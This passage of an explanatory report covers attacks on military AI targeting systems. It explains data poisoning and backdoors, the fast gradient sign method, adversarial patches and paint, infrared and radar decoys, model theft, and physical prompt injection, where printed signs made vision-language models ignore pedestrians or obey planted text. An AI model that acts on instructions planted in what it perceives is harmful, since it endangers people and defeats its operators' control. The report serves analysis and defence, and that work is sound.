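# Deceiving and copying adversary AI: military incentives, risks and prospects for restraint

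## What does it mean to attack an adversary's military AI, and what could a state gain?

A counter-AI operation is any military or intelligence action meant to degrade, mislead or exploit an opponent's artificial intelligence (AI). An army might paint stripes on its trucks so that a drone's software overlooks them. An intelligence service might slip false records into the data from which an enemy's software learns, or steal the software to study it. These operations draw on military deception and hacking, but their target is unusual because no programmer wrote the rules by which such software tells a tank from a tractor, and its makers often cannot predict where it will go wrong.

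States have an incentive to attack an adversary's military AI because armed forces now rely heavily on AI to find targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments, and treats the Maven Smart System as the best-known US military case.

### From training data to a strike order

The core of any such system is a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Models have anywhere from a few weights to billions, and training sets their values. To train a model to recognise vehicles, developers collect many images and have people label them "truck", "tank" and so on. A computer runs each image through the model, measures how far the answer is from the label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The computer gets that direction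 from the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to each weight. After many rounds, the model correctly labels most of the training images and, if all goes well, new images that resemble them.

The model has learned whatever patterns separated trucks from everything else in its training data. Training does not sort the patterns developers want from the accidental ones, as Lohn (2020) explains in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers. Most attacks on such models exploit that fact.

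A classifier assigns a label to an image or signal. An object detector also locates the object in the scene. Either can attach a confidence score to its answer, and someone has to choose the score above which the system reports a detection. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term "AI system" for the model together with its sensors, preprocessing software, fixed rules and hardware.

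Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, is an example of such an assembly in a large military. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the programme's computer-vision models, which recognise targets, from its Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that displays the models' findings alongside other intelligence. The name is now used for both. The platform can combine satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and in 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 sources. Detection models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The software then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike, comparing time, distance and fuel. A user picks one, orders the strike and watches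 the result through the same kinds of sensor. Analysts also question large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in ordinary language and use them to look for patterns across thousands of detections.

This makes Maven a decision support system, software that combines data and recommends targets or courses of action to commanders. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places such software in the first three steps of the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a standard military model of combat decisions. At least by policy, people still make the final decision. In a March 2026 post reproduced by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

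They make those decisions quickly. In US Army exercises, a targeting team of about 20 people matched the output of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports the strike figure and a rise in users from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Stanley told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. An opponent who found a weakness in Maven could interfere with a large part of how the United States now fights.

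### Where an attacker can reach the chain

Data poisoning is the earliest form of attack, because it corrupts the data from which a model learns. *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a position paper by Wendt from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers added a small yellow rectangle to some pictures of stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. The model trained on them was then very likely to misread a stop sign bearing the rectangle. A planted flaw like this, which makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, is called a backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because developers often start from public data, which others can alter. A patient opponent can also stage misleading activity and wait for the other side to record it. Maven's early models learned from thousands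 of hours of drone footage of Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Shabibi (2026) for the monitoring group Airwars. In principle, anyone who knows that the drone overhead is collecting training data can influence what it films.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the inputs to a deployed model without changing the model itself. Lohn and his colleagues started with a photograph of Healy Hall, a Gothic-looking building at Georgetown University, which a common classifier labelled a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After they altered many pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. Such an input, computed from a model's weaknesses to make it err, is called an adversarial example. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

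Theft can happen almost anywhere on the chain. A spy may copy the weights from a contractor's server, or soldiers may recover them from a crashed drone. Model extraction does not require access to the weights. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records the answers and trains a copy to reproduce them. For some models, a few hundred or a few thousand queries can be enough to work out how they behave. Classified networks help protect the platform from extraction, since a foreign service cannot simply send it pictures, but they do not protect a model aboard a drone that comes down behind enemy lines.

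How much the attacker knows matters as much as where the attack enters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its weights. The attacker can then compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, rather than the weights as in training, to find which small change to each pixel would increase the error most, and make those changes. In a black-box attack, the model's internals are hidden, so the attacker must experiment on the real system or build a substitute model and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that an input that fools the substitute also fools the target. Much academic work assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, but *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cautions that practical attackers may not work that way. Musser and colleagues found in 2023 that most attacks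 had so far taken place in research settings.

### Errors, leaks and stoppages

Computer security classifies attacks by the property they violate, and the same classification works for AI. An integrity attack makes the system give wrong answers. A confidentiality attack extracts information its owner meant to keep secret. An availability attack makes the system slow or unusable, for instance by feeding it inputs that exhaust its computing power. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US government's standard taxonomy, uses nearly the same division, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality, and then sorts attacks further by the attacker's access and knowledge. Extraction is a confidentiality attack. Evasion and poisoning are mostly used to attack integrity, though either can also be used to attack confidentiality or availability.

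A targeting system's integrity can fail in two ways. The system can miss a real target (a false negative) or report a target where there is none (a false positive). An operator who raises the confidence threshold to eliminate false positives will also lose some real targets. Because real targets are usually rare, a modest rise in the false-positive rate can greatly reduce the share of reports that are correct. Suppose that 100 missile launchers move among 9,900 other vehicles, and that a detector finds 90 of the launchers while mistaking 1 percent of the other vehicles for launchers. It produces 189 reports, and nearly half are correct. If an opponent can push the false-positive rate to 5 percent, the detector still finds 90 launchers but also produces 495 false reports, so only about 15 percent of the reports that reach the analyst are correct.

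### What a state could gain

The most obvious gain is concealment. A force that makes an adversary's detector miss it can move or wait without drawing fire. On a chain like Maven's, the omission tends to go unnoticed, because people cannot review all the imagery and may not look where the software flags nothing. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery.

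False positives help the attacker in a different way, by making the enemy waste munitions and attention. Russia already does this with cheap decoys. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes foam and wooden drones that carry a lens to imitate the radar signature of an armed Shahed. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, hypothesizes that even a decoy the enemy's software rejects will first have used some analyst time or computing capacity. There is much stronger evidence that decoys drain interceptors than that they burden classifiers.

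The pace of AI-supported warfare makes analysts' time a tempting target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials as saying that AI-supported systems in the Iran war largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. An attacker who caused such systems to produce many plausible false detections would add to those people's workload.

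Enough visible errors could also destroy an enemy's trust in its AI, which might help the attacker more than any single deception. If commanders stopped trusting its detections, they would have to check everything by hand or return to older methods, and they would lose some of the labour saving that let 20 people do the work of 2,000. The attacker would not need to keep succeeding, as long as the enemy could not tell which detections were sound. This is an inference from how much labour the system saves. However, an enemy that catches the errors early may retrain the system and end up with a better detector.

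The remaining gains are for intelligence services. A model retains traces of its training data. Membership inference estimates whether a given item was in that data, usually by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. Model inversion approximates a typical example of a given label by adjusting a random image step by step until the model assigns it that label with high confidence. Applied to an enemy's targeting model, such methods might show a state which of its own vehicles the enemy has photographed and trained its software to find. The Pentagon accepts limits on where it can train models to guard against such exposure. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior research official, said the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data.

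Finally, a state can copy abilities that it would otherwise have to develop. If it has the model's weights, it can run the model without collecting the data or paying for the training. If it doesn't, it can try distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs to gain some of its abilities. Lohn calls the military and intelligence benefits obvious, but he concludes that for the United States the benefits of offensive use often do not outweigh the downsides.

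### Deceiving people and deceiving machines

Much of what armies do against enemy AI would work equally well against a person. In January 2025, Maurin's unit did not know who held a trench, so he radioed from a Ukrainian command post and pretended to be in it. Russian soldiers came out to check, which revealed that they held it. The trick may not have involved an algorithm. The foam drones are similar, because their false signature arises at the radar and misleads any person or AI reading the screen.

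In mid-2026, photographs appeared of Russian army trucks painted with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls. Newdick (2026) points out in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that these trucks are far more conspicuous to a human observer than ordinary green ones. The paint makes sense only if the first observer is a machine. According to Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the stripes push the vehicle "out of distribution", so that it no longer resembles the images from which the classifier learned. It is not known whether the paint has saved any trucks.

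Tricks that fool only a machine fail once a person looks, so they suit hiding better than luring. An analyst checks the objects Maven detects and should catch a decoy that fools only the software, but nobody checks for objects it misses. That holds only while people check the detections carefully, which they may not always do. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven flagged a vehicle in Syria that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike that killed two men. Shabibi relates a survivor's claim that they were farm workers driving home, which the US military rejected. Either way, a software detection led people to a lethal decision during a fast operation, and a deceiver would count on those conditions.

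### A stolen model as a test range

Stealing a copy of an adversary's model helps a state deceive the original, because it can test deceptions on the copy first. Camouflage designers with a copy can try a thousand patterns in private and keep the few that work. Without one, they must test on the live system, which in war means sending out real vehicles and showing the enemy each attempt. Lohn compares his team's position in the Healy Hall experiment, where they had an exact copy of the classifier, to that of an army that has recovered a crashed spy drone and can design camouflage against others of its type.

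A copy of the model is more useful when the attacker wants a specific error than when any error will do. The altered photograph of Healy Hall had a good chance of fooling other classifiers too, but making them all answer "triceratops" would have been harder without having the models. Similarly, an army that only wants its launcher misidentified may manage with a substitute model and transfer, but it has more reason to steal the original if it wants a plywood shape identified specifically as a launcher. Experiments have measured how much stolen knowledge improves an attack in practice.

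An attack that works on a stolen copy may still fail against the real system. The owner may retrain the model, and Musser and colleagues note that attacks may not carry over between versions when developers update often. A thief who has only the model's weights also can't test the attack against the other sensors, the rules that combine them, or the analyst who reviews the model's output, and any of these may catch an attack that fooled the copy.

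## How can a targeting system be made to misclassify what it sees, and how well does this work outdoors?

The altered photograph of Healy Hall came from a short calculation, and attacks on targeting systems begin with the same one. The attacker has an image x that the model correctly labels y, for instance "truck". The attacker also has a measure L of the model's error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. The problem is to find a change δ that makes the error as large as possible while staying too small to notice:

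maximise L(x + δ, y), changing no pixel value by more than ε

Trying every combination is hopeless, because even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours contains 3,072 numbers. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, avoids the search by treating the error as a straight slope close to x. If gᵢ is the slope for number i in the image, a small change raises the error by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … and so on through all 3,072 terms. Each term is largest when δᵢ has its full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives the answer in a single step:

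x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the error. Suppose all the slopes have size 0.02 and ε is 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change few people would notice. The effects add up, so the error rises by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.03, or about 1.8, and the probability of "truck" drops from 90 percent to 14 percent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the error by only about 0.03.

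Real models are not linear, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimises the error for that label instead. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues used the one-step method with full knowledge of a small classifier to cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 percent.

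### From pixels to paint

An army can rarely edit the image inside an enemy's drone, because it would first have to break into the enemy's network. Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder there could do more destructive things. But an army can print or paint something for the drone to film. An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers only part of the scene, but the attacker can change the colours within that area as much as they like.

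Hiding from a detector is harder than fooling a classifier. A detector scores many possible boxes in each image for how likely each is to contain an object. The patch must push the score of every box that fits the truck below the reporting threshold, because the detector still reports the truck if even one box stays above it.

The drone's operator also chooses the angle, the height and the time of day. A pattern computed for one photograph may fail in the next, so designers optimise a single pattern p over many images and many random transformations t:

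choose p to maximise the average of L(x with t(p) placed in it, y) over images x and transformations t

The transformations rotate, shrink, shift and brighten the pattern. In each round, the computer picks an image and a transformation at random, finds the gradient with respect to the pattern and adjusts the pattern slightly. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. They usually add penalties for colours printers cannot reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

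Averaging over many conditions may produce a pattern that is weaker in each. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added simulated fog, rain and snow while optimising a patch for car roofs. In digital tests, the patch lowered the detector's confidence by 54 percent, compared with 73 percent for a patch optimised without weather. They concluded that simulating weather had not helped, although the weather-trained patches were slightly stronger when measured by the detector's precision.

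Averaging can't restore detail that the camera doesn't record. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express this limit in a formula. If a pattern has R cells across a side of s metres, and each pixel of the image covers g metres of ground, then each pixel spans ρ = Rg/s cells. For a pattern of 256 cells on a two-metre decal, with pixels that cover 5.6 centimetres, ρ is about 7. The camera therefore blurs a block about seven cells wide into each pixel, and the whole decal is about 36 pixels wide. With the same lens at twice the height, it would be about 18 pixels wide. A larger patch would help, but the size of a truck's roof limits how large it can be.

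### RAND's Jeep

RAND tested printed patches on a Jeep Wrangler at a desert property in Kern County, California. A drone filmed the Jeep from heights of 0 to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with patches up to four feet square fixed to it or lying along its route. The attacker had full knowledge of the target models, which were versions of a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, that the team had tuned on satellite images, on photographs from aircraft and on drone footage of a Humvee.

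When added to images digitally, the patches cut detection scores to almost nothing. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on the same test, reports mean average precision. This score runs from 0 to 100 percent and rewards a detector for finding real objects, boxing them accurately and ranking them above false detections. The larger patch cut it from 45 percent to zero for the aircraft model and from 71 to 2 percent for the Humvee model. The satellite model scored only 5 percent on clean images, so its score could not fall much.

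A patch could bring a model's score close to zero without hiding the vehicle. Recall, the share of real vehicles that a model boxed, fell from 62 to 1 percent for the aircraft model but only from 77 to 73 percent for the Humvee model. The Humvee model still boxed the Humvee most of the time, but the patch also caused many false detections, which the model ranked above the real vehicle.

The patches did far less outdoors. Zhang and colleagues reported that they disturbed the detectors at low heights but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Even at 100 feet, the example images show the detectors drawing two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Hartnett and colleagues reviewed the same footage and could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". The two findings are compatible because reporting one Jeep as two objects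 is an error but doesn't hide the Jeep.

Scale was probably a bigger problem than printing. The patches worked when the team pasted them digitally into the desert footage, and the printed versions worked to some extent when photographed up close with a phone. But in one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the background to 89.5 percent of its size cancelled the attack completely. The smaller satellite patch covered the equivalent of 48 metres in the images used to design it, while the sheet on the Jeep was 1.2 metres wide. The team optimised only one patch over random changes of scale, and reported that this did not improve the results.

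The detectors were not well matched to the desert either. None had a "Jeep" category, and each took only one to eight hours to train. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that an army would need patches at least the size of football fields to defeat aircraft at realistic distances, which would limit the method to targets that seldom move. This follows from the geometry for high-flying aircraft, but it applies less to a drone flying 50 metres above a truck that has a patch designed for that height.

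### One correct frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a very good patch would fail to hide a moving vehicle in video. If the patch worked in 99 percent of frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They think a well-designed program could build an accurate track from those detections.

Their endnote gives the condition that errors in different frames must be uncorrelated. In that case, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for n frames in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 percent after 100 frames (3.3 seconds), 5 percent after 300 frames (ten seconds) and close to zero after a minute.

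But neighbouring video frames have nearly the same angle, light, distance and background, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Suppose that whether the patch works can change only once every ten seconds, as the drone circles or the truck turns, and that each ten-second stretch has a 1 percent chance of exposing the truck. The detector still finds the truck in 1 percent of frames on average, but those frames now come in blocks of 300, and the average wait for the first block is about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. That is 300 times longer than if each frame were independent.

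Real footage lies somewhere between these cases, and RAND's calculation assumed the answer rather than measuring it. A single correct frame is also weak evidence, because a detector that raises a false alarm in one frame per thousand produces one every 33 seconds. A sensible system will therefore wait for several detections close together before it reports anything, and it may never report a vehicle that it detects only in isolated frames.

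### Car roofs at 40 and 60 metres

RAND's 100-foot limit does not always hold. Woo and Lee put printed patches on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from about 40 metres (130 feet) up and from a drone at about 60 metres (200 feet). The patches cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level at 40 metres and, depending on the car and the light, to between 21 and 75 percent at 60 metres. A patch on a moving car at 40 metres still cut confidence to about a third of normal.

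These figures measure the detector's confidence, not how many cars it missed. If a detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, a fall to 34 percent of the normal score leaves 0.31, and the detector misses the car. A fall to 75 percent leaves 0.68, and the detector still reports it. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018.

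Part of the effect may come from simply covering the roof. In Woo and Lee's digital test, the optimised roof patch cut mean average precision from 56 to 6 percent, but a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20 percent. About 70 percent of the drop therefore required no knowledge of the model. The outdoor test compared patched cars only with bare ones, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, between half and nine tenths of the apparent success of their decals against object detectors came from the mere presence of an object on the vehicle. If an army can get most of the benefit from a random pattern, it has little reason to steal a model.

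The decals worked better against a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The optimised pattern mattered, because unoptimised decals of the same size had almost no effect. Success also depended heavily on the camera's height. With the camera almost directly overhead, the simulated attack worked 69 percent of the time at 19 to 30 metres, 18 percent at 30 to 40 metres and 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. It never worked when the camera's view was more than 60 degrees off the vertical.

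Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal and photographed it on die-cast model cars, from distances scaled to the models' size. None of 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. The decal could still be as effective as it was in the comparable simulation, where it succeeded 12.1 percent of the time. Even an attack with a 13.3 percent success rate would have a 5 percent chance of failing 21 times in a row. The researchers warn against treating the result as a limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

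Painting the whole vehicle avoids some of these limits. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* compares several such schemes in a simulator. YOLOv3's average precision was 90 percent on an unpainted vehicle and 32 percent on one painted with an earlier scheme called ACTIVE.

 

The paint worked best against a camera looking down. The detector's precision was 65 percent at ground level and zero at camera elevations of 45 degrees or more. The same 2025 paper attributes the paint's weakness at low angles to unpainted parts such as the tyres, which detectors use as strong cues. Tyres are mostly hidden from a drone overhead, so the result is more worrying for aerial surveillance than the average suggests, though it comes from a simulation.

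Such patterns can also be conspicuous to people. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing patterns meant to fool both drone detectors and human observers, and criticises earlier work for concentrating on flat images. Ordinary camouflage causes a milder error. In the web photographs used in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), foliage and netting seldom hide a vehicle at close range, but they obscure the details that distinguish types of armoured vehicle.

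### Infrared

A thermal camera records the heat that a surface radiates. The power radiated per unit of area is eσT⁴, where T is the surface's temperature, σ is a constant, and e is the surface's emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how readily it radiates. Shiny foil has a low emissivity, so it looks colder than cloth at the same temperature, and a pattern made from the two materials looks like a pattern of heat. Earlier attacks used light bulbs and heating films, which, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes, need a power supply and careful control.

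In *AdvDyn* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, tested infrared patches on people. Foil patches hid the wearer from the detector YOLOv5 in 94 percent of cases indoors, 82 percent in vegetation and 53 percent in a city. Unlike the car-roof patches, these clearly owed their effect to their design, since a random patch succeeded in 5 percent of digital tests and the optimised one in 81 percent.

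Success depended heavily on the background. A fixed foil patch designed for vegetation succeeded 91 percent of the time there but only 31 percent in the city, where a foil patch designed for cities reached 80 percent. Chen and colleagues therefore built a panel that changes its emissivity electrically and can switch between patterns. It succeeded less often than the foil patch designed for each setting, at 82 percent in vegetation and 56 percent in the city. It still improves on RAND's paper sheets, because the wearer can adapt to a new background without changing clothes.

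The main tests took place at two to eight metres, much closer than most drones would be. The patch also succeeded less often against the newer detector YOLOv8, at 24 percent in digital tests. Newer detectors may still be vulnerable, because the team appears to have designed the patch against YOLOv5 and then tried it on the others. One model tested by Shrestha and colleagues also seemed immune at first, with an attack success rate of 0.5 percent, but the rate rose to 6 percent after they repaired their optimisation method.

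### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud, and paint has little effect on it. An attacker can instead use corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles that send a pulse back towards its source. A reflector one foot wide can return as strong an echo as an object of 500 square metres.

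Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle and added simulated reflectors:

| Condition | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining on images with reflectors | 56% |

They concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide because the defender can retrain, and until then the bright spots attract attention. The recovery after retraining is impressive, but the attacker in this experiment did not respond by moving the reflectors or adding more. The defender also had to know about the trick before retraining.

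The data are another reason for doubt. The vehicles came from MSTAR, a public collection that has been the main benchmark for more than 25 years. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites earlier findings that networks trained on MSTAR partly learn the background, and that a network shown only the background does better than chance. RAND's images pasted MSTAR cut-outs into larger scenes, so some of the original ground may have come with them. The retrained detector may have learned to recognize vehicles despite the reflectors, or it may have relied more on the ground around them.

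Earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew the direction from which the radar would look. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, made the simulated attacker more realistic by dropping that assumption, and still fooled a known recognition model 69 percent of the time with four simulated reflectors. They also argue, contrary to RAND, that an attacker has less need to be subtle because people find radar images hard to read. RAND would answer that simple software can find bright spots without any AI.

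Neither side can yet cite a field test. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on imaging radar, and *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) still describes a physical patch as a goal. In simulation, its attacks lower the detector's confidence, create false alarms or cause it to miss targets, so the technique may work for decoys as well as concealment.

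### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion, which combines the findings of several sensors, can make a targeting system harder to deceive because a trick that fools one sensor may not affect another. For example, radar is unaffected by a roof patch, as is radio interception by a corner reflector. How much fusion helps depends on the rule for combining the findings.

In a hypothetical system, a camera finds a launcher 90 percent of the time, radar 70 percent and radio interception 50 percent, each independently of the others. If the system reports a launcher whenever any sensor finds one, it misses 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5 percent of launchers. If a patch cuts the camera's rate to 10 percent, the system misses 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5 percent. With a majority vote, the same patch cuts the detection rate from 80 to 40 percent, because radar and radio interception must then almost always both find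 the launcher. The "any sensor" rule is much harder to evade, but it passes on every sensor's false alarms, which makes it easier to fool with decoys.

Another reason to avoid simple voting, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that several sensors can fail together. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but its software changed its classification of the woman at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. They recommend tracking each object continuously even when its label changes. This would also make a patch less effective if it works by making a detector flicker between "truck" and "building".

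Sensor fusion protects best when the sensors work on different physical principles. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes a single patch meant to fool visible and infrared cameras together, built from materials that look alike but radiate heat very differently. Against such a patch, the two cameras' failures are no longer independent, so multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often both will miss. A camera and a radar are harder to defeat with one object, but many small drones have no room for both.

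A cheaper defence needs only one camera. Zhang and colleagues suggest resizing each image and running detectors at several scales, because their patches were so sensitive to size. This should work well against a patch designed for a single scale, but less well against one optimised over many.

### Signs that a model can read

Vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in words, can be attacked in a way that RAND did not test. They sometimes treat writing in a scene as an instruction, so an attacker can use a sign without needing gradients or an invisible pattern.

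Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used a program to search for effective wording, colours and placement for misleading signs. In simulation, the signs succeeded in up to 95.5 percent of cases against a system that tracks objects from the air and up to 72.8 percent against one that chooses where a drone should land. On a real robotic ground vehicle, they succeeded at least 87 percent of the time. A sign reading "Proceed" made a driving model ignore pedestrians only after the researchers changed the sign's colours.

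The attacker in that study could query the target model beforehand and knew its standing instructions. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, removed both advantages. Their attacker knew little more than the name of the model or system and could not see the user's request. Printed text still misled ten models in 70 to 98 percent of simulated trials. It also worked more than 80 percent of the time on a camera-equipped ground vehicle, despite changes in distance, rotation, light and motion blur.

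Physical conditions weaken these text attacks less than they weaken patches, probably because people designed letters to stay legible in varied conditions. A word means much the same to every model that can read it, while a patch depends on fine detail that one model happens to respond to. Resolution is still a limit, so a sign would have to be very large for a drone to read it from several hundred metres. Both physical tests used ground vehicles at short range. *InfraQR* (2026) extends attacks on vision-language models to infrared images, using a pattern instead of words, but only digitally.

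How much this attack matters in war depends on how armed forces use such models. A model that describes a scene, chooses which object to track or summarises detections for an analyst might follow instructions on a sign, but a conventional detector that only draws boxes around trucks cannot. Like other tricks that fool only a machine, the attack is most dangerous where the model acts before a person checks the image.

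## What have armed forces done to deceive enemy AI?

Armed forces have used decoys, paint and old tyres, sometimes in combat, in ways that could mislead enemy AI. Some of the decoys clearly drew fire, but a person may have picked the target, or a radar may have shown an echo that would mislead anyone. Proving that a decoy fooled a classifier would require a record of what the enemy's software detected, and no public account of the following cases includes one.

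| Measure | Country | Kind of evidence | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme for attacking data, algorithms and computing power | China | Military writing | None reported |
| Decoy guns at the Zhurihe training grounds | China | Exercise | Drew fire |
| Software for seeing through camouflage and for jamming | China | Procurement requests | Unknown |
| Foam and wooden decoy drones | Russia | Combat use | Draw interceptors |
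| Tyres on parked bombers | Russia | Combat use | Unknown |
| Striped trucks | Russia | Combat use | Unknown |
| Inflatable guns with false radio signals | United States | Exercise | Drew fire |
| GARD and SABER | United States | Research programmes | Aimed at defence and testing |

### China's scheme: data, algorithms and computing power

The most detailed public scheme comes from China. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls the adoption of AI "intelligentization", which RAND (2026) describes as a top priority of Xi Jinping. PLA writers have also considered how to fight an enemy that adopts AI. Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham summarise their ideas in *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Defense One, November 2025). In May 2025, PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, divided an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that the most reliable way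 to defeat it is to hit all three at once.

Attacks on data change what the enemy's sensors record or what its models learn. A force can poison the enemy's data with junk or corrupted examples. It can also fit a vehicle with coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's appearance, heat, radar echo and engine vibration.

Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs such as adversarial examples. The Chinese writers also propose disrupting a model's "reward" signals, the scores from which some models learn by trial and error, so that the model wastes time on fruitless searches. Most deployed image classifiers do not use rewards, so this would apply only to systems that keep learning in the field or use rewards to choose their actions.

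Attacks on computing power can be physical, such as a missile strike on a data centre, or they can overload the system. If a system can process 1,000 signals a second and an opponent adds enough electromagnetic clutter that 2,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 1,000 signals every second. After one minute the backlog is 60,000, and a new signal waits another minute before the system examines it. By then a mobile launcher may have left. This attack works without fooling the model, but a defender who can discard the clutter with little computation will avoid most of the delay.

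### How far PLA Daily shows policy

Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, surveyed 52 Chinese articles published between 2017 and 2020, 69 percent of them in PLA Daily. They cautioned that the ideas "may not represent official policy" and might not reflect the technology the PLA was developing. The writers disagreed about what AI would do to warfare, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought the PLA would have to reach a consensus before it could write doctrine.

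But the survey also suggests that the scheme is more than one author's idea. Chinese writers were already calling data, algorithms and computing power the foundations of AI warfare, and expected armies to manipulate an enemy's data and algorithms and degrade its computers. The scheme also fits "system destruction warfare", an established Chinese concept of paralysing an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command systems. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the Pentagon considers this concept the likely main theory behind China's way of war. The PLA Daily articles therefore show that this line of thought has lasted for years and suits official doctrine, but not that the PLA has units, weapons or orders for carrying it out.

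### The decoy guns at Zhurihe

The best-known practical example is an exercise at Zhurihe, a training area in the Gobi Desert. The commander of Red Force had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real units and troops. Blue Force, which plays the enemy, bombarded what it took to be Red's artillery and so gave away its own positions. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers halted the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

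Singer and Graham write that the ruse tricked Blue's AI-assisted targeting. They do not say what the software reported or whether Blue's officers would have made the same mistake without it. A decoy gun that looks real and appears to transmit like a real unit should fool people too. The loss figure also depends on the controllers' rules, since nobody fired live shells at Blue.

Other Chinese training aims to protect the PLA from the same tricks. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so that pilots had to tell them apart. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could come to depend on their software, and recommended simulations in which the software gives bad advice and officers practise overriding it. This suggests the PLA thinks its own AI can be deceived too.

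### What the PLA asks for and what Chinese companies sell

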